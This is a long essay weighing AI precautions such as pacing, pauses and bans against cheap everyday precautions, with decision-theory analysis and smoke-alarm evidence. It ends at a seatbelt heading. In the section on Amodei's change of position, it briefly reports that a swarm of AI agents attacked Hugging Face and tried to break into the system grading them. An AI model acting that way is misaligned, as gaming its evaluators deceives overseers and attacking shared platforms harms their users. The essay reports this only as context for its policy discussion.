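# Cheap everyday precautions and costly AI precautions: how far the comparison holds

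## The comparison with smoke detectors and the AI precautions it supports

Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring large benefits, but a number of the researchers who build it think it also carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Companies and governments can take precautions against that outcome, from publishing safety reports to stopping development altogether. Advocates of such precautions often compare them to smoke detectors, seatbelts and insurance, which people pay for without expecting a fire or a crash and without being thought alarmist. The comparison is easy to make when the proposed precaution is cheap. Slowing or stopping AI, however, could set back economic growth, medical progress and strategic position, and people disagree about how large those losses would be and who would bear them.

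Here, the *premium* of a precaution is everything people give up for it, including money, delay, forgone benefits and lost position. (An *insurance premium*, the sum a customer pays for a policy, is only one kind.) The *expected loss* from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a $300,000 house is an expected loss of $300. *Risk reduction* is how much a precaution lowers the probability of the harm, in percentage points. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time, and *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at almost every task. A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable models, for a fixed or open-ended period. *Pacing* slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

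### The argument and its missing step

The argument from everyday prudence runs as follows:

1. A harm need not be likely to justify a precaution.
2. Sensible people already act on this at home and in their cars.
3. AI catastrophe is a serious possibility.
4. So precautions against AI catastrophe are sensible.

The easiest part of the comparison to defend is the claim that unlikely harms can deserve attention. The philosopher Huw Price uses the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) as a slogan for the principle that the worse the possible harm, the smaller the probability that people may safely ignore. He illustrates it with ships' captains who ignore iceberg warnings and with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold would make its rubber seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic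 failure, while engineers put the real figure near 1 in 100 launches. For AI that threatens the species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that people should take the risk seriously, but he recommends no particular measure.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that risks of one in a million or more are nothing like "Pascal's mugging", because people guard against them all the time. In that thought experiment, a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an astronomical reward that is extremely unlikely to arrive. The essay gives several everyday examples with rough numbers. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners carry a second one and pilots rehearse the failure. Crossing a road without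 looking brings a risk of injury of perhaps 8 in a million. Looking both ways is still sensible, because one careless crossing a day for seventy years would bring the chance of injury to nearly one in five.

Whether AI catastrophe belongs among these risks is more contested. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is unpersuaded and worries more about what people will do to one another with AI. The evidence is also weaker, because engineers have long records of engine failures but nobody has a record of superintelligences. One reader of the forum essay objected on these grounds that a small probability deserves trust only if strong evidence supports it. The essayist preferred to discount a shaky estimate,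 by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then act on the result. That seems the better approach, and the argument holds up fairly well under it, since even a hundredth of Hubinger's 10% is 1 in 1,000, far above the risks for which pilots train.

But none of the four steps includes a price, and the household cases don't need one. A smoke detector costs so little that its owner never has to work out how likely a fire is, or how many percentage points the detector takes off the chance of dying in one. Nobody disputes the price, which is printed on the box, and the buyer lives with the people the detector protects. The full argument therefore also assumes that the precaution costs little compared with the expected loss it prevents, which people leave unstated because it is so plainly true of smoke detectors. That assumption probably still holds if the conclusion is that AI companies should publish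 safety reports, but it can't be taken for granted if the conclusion is a pause. Someone then has to show that a pause would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost, which can't be done by appealing to common sense about fires.

Price's own examples are closer to the AI case than a smoke detector is, because the precaution in both was delay. The captain would have had to slow the ship. NASA would have had to wait for warmer weather, and one shuttle manager asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. Delay was a real burden and people resented it, but for NASA it meant postponing only one flight, with seven lives at stake.

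A smoke detector also has a known effect, and it does not make fires more likely. A pause in AI development might increase the danger if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. A precaution is worth only the risk it removes, so a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe is not enough to justify one. A measure that reduced a 10% risk to 9.9% would remove only a tenth of a percentage point.

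### Who makes the comparison, and what they conclude

Most people who cite seatbelts or insurance when arguing for AI precautions propose something fairly cheap. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used seatbelts as a contrast in New Hampshire Public Radio's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017). He wrote that people "messed up with cars and then invented seat belts", and that learning this way would be disastrous with superintelligent AI because even one mistake could be too many. He called for public funding for AI safety research, a treaty against autonomous weapons and a fairer division of the wealth that AI creates, but not for a pause.

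Elon Musk used the same history to argue for an AI regulator. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he criticised the car industry's campaign against seatbelts and called for a federal agency like those that oversee aviation and drugs, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. "We should have oversight of some kind," he said.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, want insurance to reward responsible AI development, similarly to how the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 promoted fire safety. Besides compensating people whose houses burned, the mutual encouraged building in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. The emphasis on prevention matters because nobody would be left to collect on a policy after human extinction.

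The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is unusually open about what slowing down could sacrifice. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he grants that AI might bring extraordinary growth and medical breakthroughs. But he argues that a bet on doubling life expectancy is worth little if it comes with a risk that everyone dies, and that it may be worthwhile to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later". He considers both sides, but his argument depends heavily on how long "a bit" is, and he does not say how many years he means.

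The clearest everyday analogy for a full stop to AI development comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not be enough: "You need to stop the car!" The analogy describes the danger well, if one accepts that the precipice is there. But like the smoke detector comparison, it understates the downsides of the precaution. A driver who stops in fog only arrives late, whereas an AI developer that stops may be overtaken by others who reach the danger first.

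### Amodei's change of position

Häggström was criticizing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose views changed considerably in 2026. Earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei took cars, airplanes and drugs as the best models for AI regulation, which are useful products that can kill many people if their makers are careless. On that basis he argued for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. He acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes, and that harsher measures might then be necessary.

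By September, Amodei wanted the whole field to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he likens studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues what its makers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Two things changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI's growing ability to help build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, had drastically sped up progress. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions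 of dollars of damage. That would fall well short of extinction, but he expects the scale to grow from there. He believes that current models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also feels the loss that delaying AI could bring. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated his opposition to stopping or pausing AI, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be made safe. He instead proposes a federal law that combines risk assessment, testing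 and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He was comparing the delay with a developer's *lead*, the time by which its best models are ahead of a rival's. Critics compare the same steps with the danger and find them tiny. Häggström wrote that he should have put the proposed speed at 85 km/h rather than 50, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry badly inadequate.

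### The precautions in order of cost

As of December 2026 the main proposals, from the cheapest to the most expensive, are roughly these:

1. Published risk assessments and incident reports. Developers must disclose their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 already imposes such duties, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.
2. Outside testing and embedded evaluators. Under Amodei's proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Embedded evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, would also work inside the company with access like an employee's, an arrangement with precedents in banking.
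3. A waiting period. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
4. Pacing across the industry. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
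5. A multi-year international halt. Governments, including those of the United States and China, would have to stop the training of more capable models for years and check one another's compliance.
6. A legal ban on superintelligence. Legislators would have to define superintelligence precisely enough to enforce the law before anyone had built it, and the ban would last until they repealed it.

The order of the last two is debatable. A halt stops all progress at the frontier for a time, while a ban could still allow AI to improve below the forbidden level. Which one gives up more of AI's benefits depends on how long the halt lasts and how many of those benefits require superintelligence.

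A cheap precaution is also not necessarily worth its cost. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Four months is about a third of the shorter period that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

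The comparison with smoke detectors can therefore justify considering a precaution, but choosing among precautions requires other kinds of evidence. We need to know how much a given reduction in risk is worth, whether smoke detectors, seatbelts and insurance are as effective and cheap as people suppose, and what happened when societies spent heavily to prevent an uncertain harm. For each AI measure, we also need to know how many percentage points of risk it would remove, and how much it would slow economic growth, delay medical advances and reduce a country's lead. Patients waiting for a cure would bear some of the burden, while much of the benefit might go to people not yet born. We also need to know who else would bear it and whether they would agree to do so.

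## When a precaution is worth its price

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a loss of size L will happen with probability p, and that a precaution costing C would lower that probability by d. People who do nothing have an expected loss of p × L. People who take the precaution pay C for certain and keep an expected loss of (p − d) × L. Someone neutral to risk, who cares only about the average result, should take it if

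C + (p − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

C < d × L.

The original probability p has dropped out and matters only as a ceiling on d, because no precaution can remove more risk than there is. For a $300,000 house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down, a precaution that halved the risk would be worth up to $150, and one that removed a tenth of it would be worth up to $30. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the *break-even risk reduction*, C/L, which is the smallest d that justifies the cost. This form is convenient for AI because people who disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe can still agree on how much risk a given measure would have to remove.

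To use the rule when the loss is a life, we need a figure for L. Economists estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people each pay $100 for a measure that lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies use about $10 million or more when they set safety policy. Consumption per person in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a value of $10 million for the remaining life of an average American equals roughly 180 years of consumption.

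With these figures, giving up 1% of one year's consumption, or $560, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.0056 percentage points, about 1 in 18,000. Giving up 30%, or $16,800, is worthwhile if the risk falls by at least about 0.17 percentage points. Both thresholds are low. Under this rule, even a measure that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would be worth $10,000 to each person.

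The same $10 million value per life applies to any deaths a precaution causes. If a precaution delayed medical progress enough to raise everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, that would add $1,000 per person to its cost.

### Why the rule fails for very large premiums

The value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange for small changes, and it doesn't stay constant as the changes grow. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics of risk reduction, give the standard formula:

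value of a statistical life = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

Here u(w) is the utility, or satisfaction, of being alive with wealth w, and v(w) is the utility of dying and leaving w behind. u′(w) and v′(w) are the extra utility of one more dollar in each case. The numerator is what a person loses by dying, and the denominator is what a dollar is worth to them on average. Both depend on wealth, so the answer changes as people pay. Someone who has already given up half their income will give up the next dollar much less readily than the first.

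Jones assumes a fairly standard curve, on which halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Applying that curve to a single year's sacrifice, with the value of the remaining life held fixed, changes the break-even figures as follows:

| Share of a year's consumption given up | Amount | Break-even risk reduction, straight-line rule | Break-even risk reduction, with the curve |
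|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $560 | 0.0056 points | 0.0057 points |
| 10% | $5,600 | 0.056 points | 0.062 points |
| 30% | $16,800 | 0.17 points | 0.24 points |
| 90% | $50,400 | 0.50 points | 5.0 points |

The straight-line rule is almost exact for cheap precautions but wrong by a factor of ten for ruinously expensive ones. In Jones's model of safety spending, a straight-line approximation puts the best level of spending at 40% of national income a year for a decade, while the exact solution is 15.8%. They differ partly because the approximation also leaves out the diminishing returns to safety work.

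The $10 million figure may also not apply to a catastrophe. Many of the estimates come from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, where the risks are small and other people survive. The figure also leaves out everyone not yet born. Counting them would increase L and make a precaution easier to justify, by how much depends on the weight they are given.

### Paying more than the expected loss

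So far we have assumed that the buyer is neutral to risk, but people who buy insurance are not. Insurers have to cover their expenses, so the average customer pays in more than they get back. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and choice*, trace the accepted explanation to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that each extra unit of money adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before, and suggested that the relationship was logarithmic.

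Suppose a homeowner has $400,000, including a $300,000 house, and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that destroys the house. The expected loss is $300. On Bernoulli's curve, the owner would pay up to about $554 for full insurance, because a dollar matters more to someone left with $100,000 after a fire than to someone who still has $400,000.

Even cautious people need not insure everything. In 1968 the economist Jan Mossin showed that, if customers can choose how much cover to buy, full cover is optimal only at a fair price, meaning one no higher than the expected payout. *Mossin's Theorem for Upper‐Limit Insurance Policies* (Schlesinger, 2006) extends the proof to policies that cap the payout. *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* (2002) restates the theorem to question Norway's sick pay, which gave employees full wages for short absences without a doctor's note.

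The two results are consistent. Suppose the homeowner's insurer charges 50% above the expected payout, so that full cover costs $450. If the choice is all or nothing, the owner buys it, since $450 is less than the $554 they would pay at most. But an owner free to choose the amount would insure only about $167,000 of the $300,000. Every dollar of cover carries the same surcharge, but the last few are worth less to an owner who would already have recovered most of the loss. So risk aversion can justify paying more than the expected loss, but it doesn't justify eliminating a risk completely whatever the price.

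### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

A pause in AI development is not insurance, which affects how far this reasoning applies to it. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated three ways of dealing with a possible loss. *Insurance* moves the loss to somebody else. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller if it occurs. (Here the term does not mean setting money aside.) *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely. Courbage and colleagues class sprinklers and seatbelts as self-insurance, since neither prevents the fire or the crash, and stronger locks as self-protection. Good brakes do both, because they prevent some collisions and make others less severe.

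A smoke detector belongs in the same category as the seatbelt because it doesn't stop fires from starting but gives people time to get out. A pause belongs with the locks because it is meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The classification depends on which loss is meant. If the loss is a death in a fire, the detector lowers its probability and so also counts as self-protection. This somewhat helps the comparison between everyday precautions and a pause, except for insurance, which does nothing to prevent the loss.

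Ehrlich and Becker also found that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who buy more of one want less of the other. They found that insurance may, however, increase self-protection. An insured person has less to lose and may become careless, but if the insurer charges less to customers who take precautions, they have a reason to take more. Proposals to make AI safer through insurance depend on this second effect, which requires that insurers can tell which developers are careful.

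### Why cautious people may spend less on prevention

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that people who dislike risk more will spend more on self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but not necessarily on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely.

An example from Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, shows why. Someone with 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to bring that chance down to 35%. The possible results are:

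| | No loss | Loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not pay | 200 (35% chance) | 100 (65% chance) | 135 |
| Pays 30 | 170 (65% chance) | 70 (35% chance) | 135 |

The payment is exactly fair, because it costs 30 and reduces the expected loss by 30. It also leaves the variance of the results unchanged. But someone who pays and suffers the loss anyway ends up with 70, which is worse than any result possible without paying. Insurance never does this, because it pays out when the loss happens. Self-protection costs the same whether or not the loss happens, and only changes the odds. A person with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility curve would turn the offer down, because the gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 127.5 without the payment, but only 124.6 with it.

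The chance of loss in this example is unusually high. If the chance of losing 100 is 10%, and a payment of 5 reduces it to 5%, the price is again fair, but now the same person accepts. To them, refusing is worth as much as a certain 186.6, and accepting as much as a certain 188.1. For quadratic utility curves, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that greater aversion to risk raises spending on self-protection when the probability of loss is below one half, and lowers it when the probability is above one half. This is because the outcome is most uncertain when the odds are even, so moving from 10% to 5% reduces the uncertainty, while moving from 90% to 80% increases it. For other curves, the threshold lies elsewhere and depends on the person's preferences, which makes it hard to test.

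Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, identified a second influence, *prudence*. Economists call a person prudent if the value of an extra dollar to that person falls quickly at first as they become richer, then more slowly (formally, the third derivative of utility is positive). This differs from the ordinary sense of the word, which describes someone who takes precautions. People who are prudent in the economic sense save more when their future income is uncertain, and if they must face an additional gamble, they prefer to face it when they are well off.

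Eeckhoudt and Gollier took as a benchmark the amount that a risk-neutral person would choose to spend. If that amount leaves the probability of loss at one half, every prudent person spends less and every imprudent person spends more, whether or not they are averse to risk. The last dollar spent at the benchmark reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For anyone else, the benefit of spending it is the value of an extra dollar averaged over all the levels of wealth between the bad outcome and the good one, and the cost is the value of an extra dollar at those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a prudent person, the curve of this value against wealth sags below a straight line drawn between the two outcomes, so at even odds the cost is greater than the benefit.

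If the benchmark leaves the probability above one half, risk aversion and prudence both reduce spending. If it leaves the probability below one half, risk aversion raises spending and prudence lowers it, so the outcome depends on which is stronger.

Timing can reverse the effect of prudence. In Menegatti's (2009) *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, people pay for prevention in one period and face the risk in the next. When the probability of loss is one half, prudent people spend more on prevention than risk-neutral people. The payment no longer comes out of the wealth they will have when the loss strikes, so paying early is a bit like saving. The experimental evidence does not settle which model describes people better. Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021), in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, report one experiment in which more prudent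 participants did invest less in prevention, and another in which people invested too little regardless of when the loss came.

The paradox probably matters less for AI than it first appears to. It arises mostly near even odds, and an estimate such as Hubinger's, somewhat above 10%, is well below that. A pause also comes before the danger it is meant to avert. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how well a pause would work, and someone who dislikes risk may reasonably dislike the risk of spending on a measure that fails. Peter notes that when the effectiveness of self-protection is uncertain, the link between risk aversion and spending is even harder to determine.

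### When the loss is death

All these results concern money, and they depend on the person who pays and loses being around to regret the payment. If the loss is death, and the dead have no use for money, that worst case is no worse than dying without having paid. Someone who faces a probability p of death, and can pay C to lower it by d, should then do so if

(1 − p + d) × u(w − C) > (1 − p) × u(w).

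The payment counts only if the person lives. Suppose someone with 200 can eliminate a 10% risk of death, and death has zero utility. A risk-neutral person would pay up to 20, while someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth would pay up to 38.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, analyzed the general case. If people don't care what they leave behind, aversion to financial risk raises both the value of a statistical life and the amount they would pay to eliminate the danger. If they do care about their heirs, the effect is ambiguous, since heirs will miss the money. The first result also requires that the two people being compared would be indifferent between life and death at zero wealth and would put the same total price on staying alive. When they instead compared people with the same value of a statistical life, the risk-averse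 ones paid less for a large reduction in risk. The later published version, *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2004), describes the relationship as ambiguous under many plausible assumptions.

The second comparison is the relevant one for anyone who starts from the official $10 million. That figure already reflects how people trade money against danger, so people's caution is no reason to multiply it again. If anything, caution about money raises the break-even figures for large premiums.

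The assumption that money has no value in the bad outcome fits extinction better than an ordinary death, because extinction leaves no heirs. It does not fit disasters that leave survivors, such as the damage Amodei fears from a swarm of AI agents. A country might pause, lose its lead and then suffer an attack by a rival's AI. Its citizens would then be like the person left with 70, with reason to wish their country had never paused. I therefore expect the case for costly self-protection to be stronger against extinction than against lesser harms of the same expected size, provided that the measure lowers the probability of the harm.

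### Risks on both sides

The break-even rule assumed that a precaution only removes risk. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators often overlook the dangers their measures create. They distinguished the *target risk*, which a measure is meant to reduce, from the *countervailing risks* that it increases. Countervailing risks may be the same kind as the target risk or a different kind, and may affect the same people or others.

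A pause could lead to deaths from disease if it delays a cure, and could raise the risk of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent if careless developers carry on. The d in the rule should therefore be the net reduction in risk, after subtracting any risk the pause adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs 30% of a year's consumption, removes 0.5 percentage points of risk at the companies that stop and adds 0.4 points elsewhere. The net reduction is 0.1 points, less than even the straight-line requirement of 0.17, although the gross reduction is nearly three times that requirement.

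The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point against the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against serious threats before science has confirmed them. In its strong form, the principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere that this forbids both action and inaction, because both usually carry risks. Applied to AI, the principle would prohibit developing superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and also prohibit halting development, which might let people die of diseases that AI would have cured. In his view, people think the strong principle gives guidance only because they notice some of the risks and neglect the others.

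One reply is that few governments have adopted anything so strong. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment provides only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. As *The Idea of Precaution* points out, this is narrower than precaution in daily life, where people take a raincoat because the weather looks unsettled. The Rio wording escapes Sunstein's objection, but "cost-effective" leaves open how much to give up for a precaution, so it doesn't settle whether to pause.

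The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more ambitious defense in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Borrowing from John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the alternatives could have outcomes they cannot accept. For AI, the third condition clearly holds and the first arguably does. The second is much harder to accept on behalf of someone with a fatal illness, because the supposedly safe option guarantees them very little.

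Sunstein himself proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes, which he developed in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argued that governments should take full account of a catastrophe's expected harm, even if it is improbable, and pay something extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thought it might be sensible to eliminate the worst outcome. But he still counted the precaution's cost and the risks it creates.

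There is a good economic reason for the extra margin. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* argues that a country can be almost risk-neutral about ordinary health risks because it spreads them over many people. When a risk is too large to spread, the country should act like a single risk-averse person and pay more for each unit of health it protects. A catastrophe that strikes everybody at once is the extreme case. Sunstein's narrower principle seems the most usable of these replies. In practice it amounts to the break-even rule with a net d and some allowance for risk aversion, and its users still have to estimate how much risk a pause would remove.

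### The value of keeping options open

A precaution may also be worth taking because it gives us time to learn. Courbage and colleagues illustrate this with a project that brings a benefit of 1 immediately and later turns out to be worth either 3 or −3, with equal probability. Nobody can stop the project once it has begun. Starting now has an expected value of 1, so the project passes the ordinary rule. But someone who waits until the truth is known gives up the immediate 1 and starts the project only if it is worth 3, for an average of 1.5, so waiting is better. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, here 1.5, the *option value*.

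The example depends on two assumptions. One is that the project is irreversible. If its owners could abandon it when bad news came, they would start at once, collect the 1 and keep the average of 1.5 as well. Similarly, a reliable way to shut down a dangerous AI system would remove much of the reason to wait. Without one, releasing a superintelligence that might escape human control is about as irreversible as a decision can be.

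The other assumption is that waiting brings information. If the chance that the delay reveals the truth is q, waiting is worth 1.5 × q, which exceeds 1 only when q is more than two-thirds. Amodei's change of mind about slowing down follows the same logic, since it depended partly on how much researchers could learn from the models available at the time. People who favor a pause therefore need to say what researchers would learn during it, and a pause that also stopped researchers from studying capable models could undermine its purpose.

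The prospect of learning doesn't always favor caution, either. In models of climate policy, today's emissions add to tomorrow's damage, and Courbage and colleagues describe cases in which people who expect better information emit *more* now because they will be able to adjust later. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that, for a common family of utility curves, scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if aversion to risk is fairly weak, with a coefficient below 1. Jones's curve has a coefficient of 2. This result probably has little bearing on extinction, after which nobody can adjust, but it is relevant to AI harms that build up gradually and people could later correct.

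Delay can also have irreversible effects. A developer that waits six weeks can usually resume where it left off, and most of the benefits of its next model arrive six weeks late. But those benefits come too late for patients who die in the meantime, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes such deaths central to his model of when to launch superintelligence. A company or country that gives up its lead may also never recover it. The climate literature makes a similar point about equipment that reduces pollution. Money spent on the equipment can't be recovered, so the chance of learning that it was unnecessary is a reason to hold off buying it.

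How easily a slowdown can be reversed depends largely on its terms. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days ends by itself, and if researchers learn nothing from it, the loss is limited to that time. A multi-year halt gives them more time to learn, but it also gives rivals more time to catch up and makes research teams more likely to disperse. A ban that lasts until legislators repeal it could remain in force after the evidence has changed, unless they include a date or a test for lifting it.

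## What smoke detectors, seatbelts and insurance cost and deliver

The comparison depends on everyday precautions being cheap and effective. Records of fires, crashes and insurance claims provide evidence on both points.

### Smoke alarms

A basic battery-powered smoke alarm costs about $10 to $20 and should be replaced after ten years. It guards against a small risk. Fires killed 3,920 civilians in the United States in 2024, about three-quarters of them in homes, according to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*. That is roughly 2,900 deaths among about 132 million households, or one for every 45,000.

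The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit that writes fire codes, reported in 2024 that working smoke alarms lower the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). This standard figure compares deaths per 1,000 reported fires in homes with and without a working alarm. Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety* reports that from 2018 to 2022, 43% of home fire deaths occurred in homes with no alarm and another 16% in homes where the alarm failed.

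These numbers are observational. Households with working alarms may also smoke less, live in newer buildings or be better able to get out, and any of these would lower their death rate even if the alarm made no difference. The NFPA's own data show signs of this *confounding*. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) compared homes that had alarms but no sprinklers with homes that had neither. The death rate was 23% lower with battery alarms and 63% lower with alarms wired to the mains. Wired alarms are more reliable, sounding in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, against 81% for battery alarms, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. Building codes have long required wired alarms in new homes, so a wired alarm is partly a sign of a newer building.

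The way fires are reported also distorts the comparison, in both directions. Some alarm systems call the fire department automatically, even for a burnt pan, which adds harmless fires to the record and makes alarms look more effective. But when an alarm wakes someone in time to put out a small fire, that person may never report it, so the record omits a case where the alarm worked. Such unreported fires may help explain why deaths per 1,000 reported home fires rose from 7.1 in 1980 to 8.9 in 2024, even though the share of American households with an alarm grew from under a quarter in 1977 to nearly all today. The number of reported fires halved between 1977 and 2017. Alarms probably contributed to that drop, as did the decline in smoking.

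A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002) ran one in 40 deprived electoral wards of inner London, reported in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*. They paired wards with similar levels of deprivation and chose one of each pair at random to receive alarms. Door to door, 20,050 alarms were given away with batteries, fittings, leaflets in several languages and an offer of free installation. Over the next two years, the rate of fire injuries was 1.3 times as high in the wards that received alarms as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.9). The trial found no benefit, though it could not rule out a useful effect on serious injuries.

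Researchers found out why when they visited a sample of public housing 12 to 18 months later. Only 16% of the homes in the wards with free alarms had one installed and working, compared with 17% in the other wards. The trial therefore showed that giving people alarms didn't lead to more working alarms in those wards, but it provides little evidence about whether a working alarm saves lives.

An earlier program in Oklahoma City had appeared much more successful. Serious fire injuries fell by 80% in the area that received alarms and rose by 8% in the rest of the city. But the study was not randomized, and the organizers had chosen a high-risk area, where injuries might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad period. Installation seems to matter. *Community Fire Risk Reduction*, a before-and-after study of a program in Surrey, Canada, found that visits by firefighters who inspected and installed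 alarms were among the program's most effective measures, while leaflets hung on doors and packages of materials were much less effective.

Many installed alarms stop working because their owners disable them. In a 2010 poll reported by Ahrens, 63% of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year said that normal cooking, smoking or steam had set it off the last time, and 5% said it had alerted them to a real fire. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become a fire. Missing or disconnected batteries accounted for 43% of failures in fires that should have triggered the alarm, and dead batteries for another 25%. When the Dallas fire department revisited homes where it had installed long-life alarms about ten years earlier, 22% of the alarms still worked.

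### What an alarm has to achieve

Even with these doubts, smoke alarms are easily worth buying. Suppose a household buys three alarms at $20 each and replaces them every ten years, so they cost $6 a year. At $10 million per life, they break even if they prevent 0.6 deaths per million households a year. The average risk is about 22 per million, so they need to remove only about 3% of it. The NFPA's comparison suggests they remove 60%, so they would be worth buying even if confounding accounted for 95% of the apparent benefit.

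Besides the purchase price, smoke alarms involve batteries, monthly testing and false alarms. If a household counts these as another $30 a year, the alarms must remove 16% of the risk to be worth having. They probably still remove that much if somebody keeps them working.

Sprinklers are harder to justify than smoke alarms. In Ahrens's figures, the death rate was 63% lower in homes with wired alarms alone and 90% lower in homes with both wired alarms and sprinklers. If the difference were entirely due to the sprinklers, they would remove another 27% of the original risk. That is about 6 deaths per million households a year, which makes sprinklers worth $60 a year to each household. A system that cost $6,000 and lasted 30 years would cost $200 a year before interest. The lives saved would not justify that expense in an average home, but the system might still be worthwhile for a household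 at high risk, or for the injuries and property damage it prevented.

### Seatbelts

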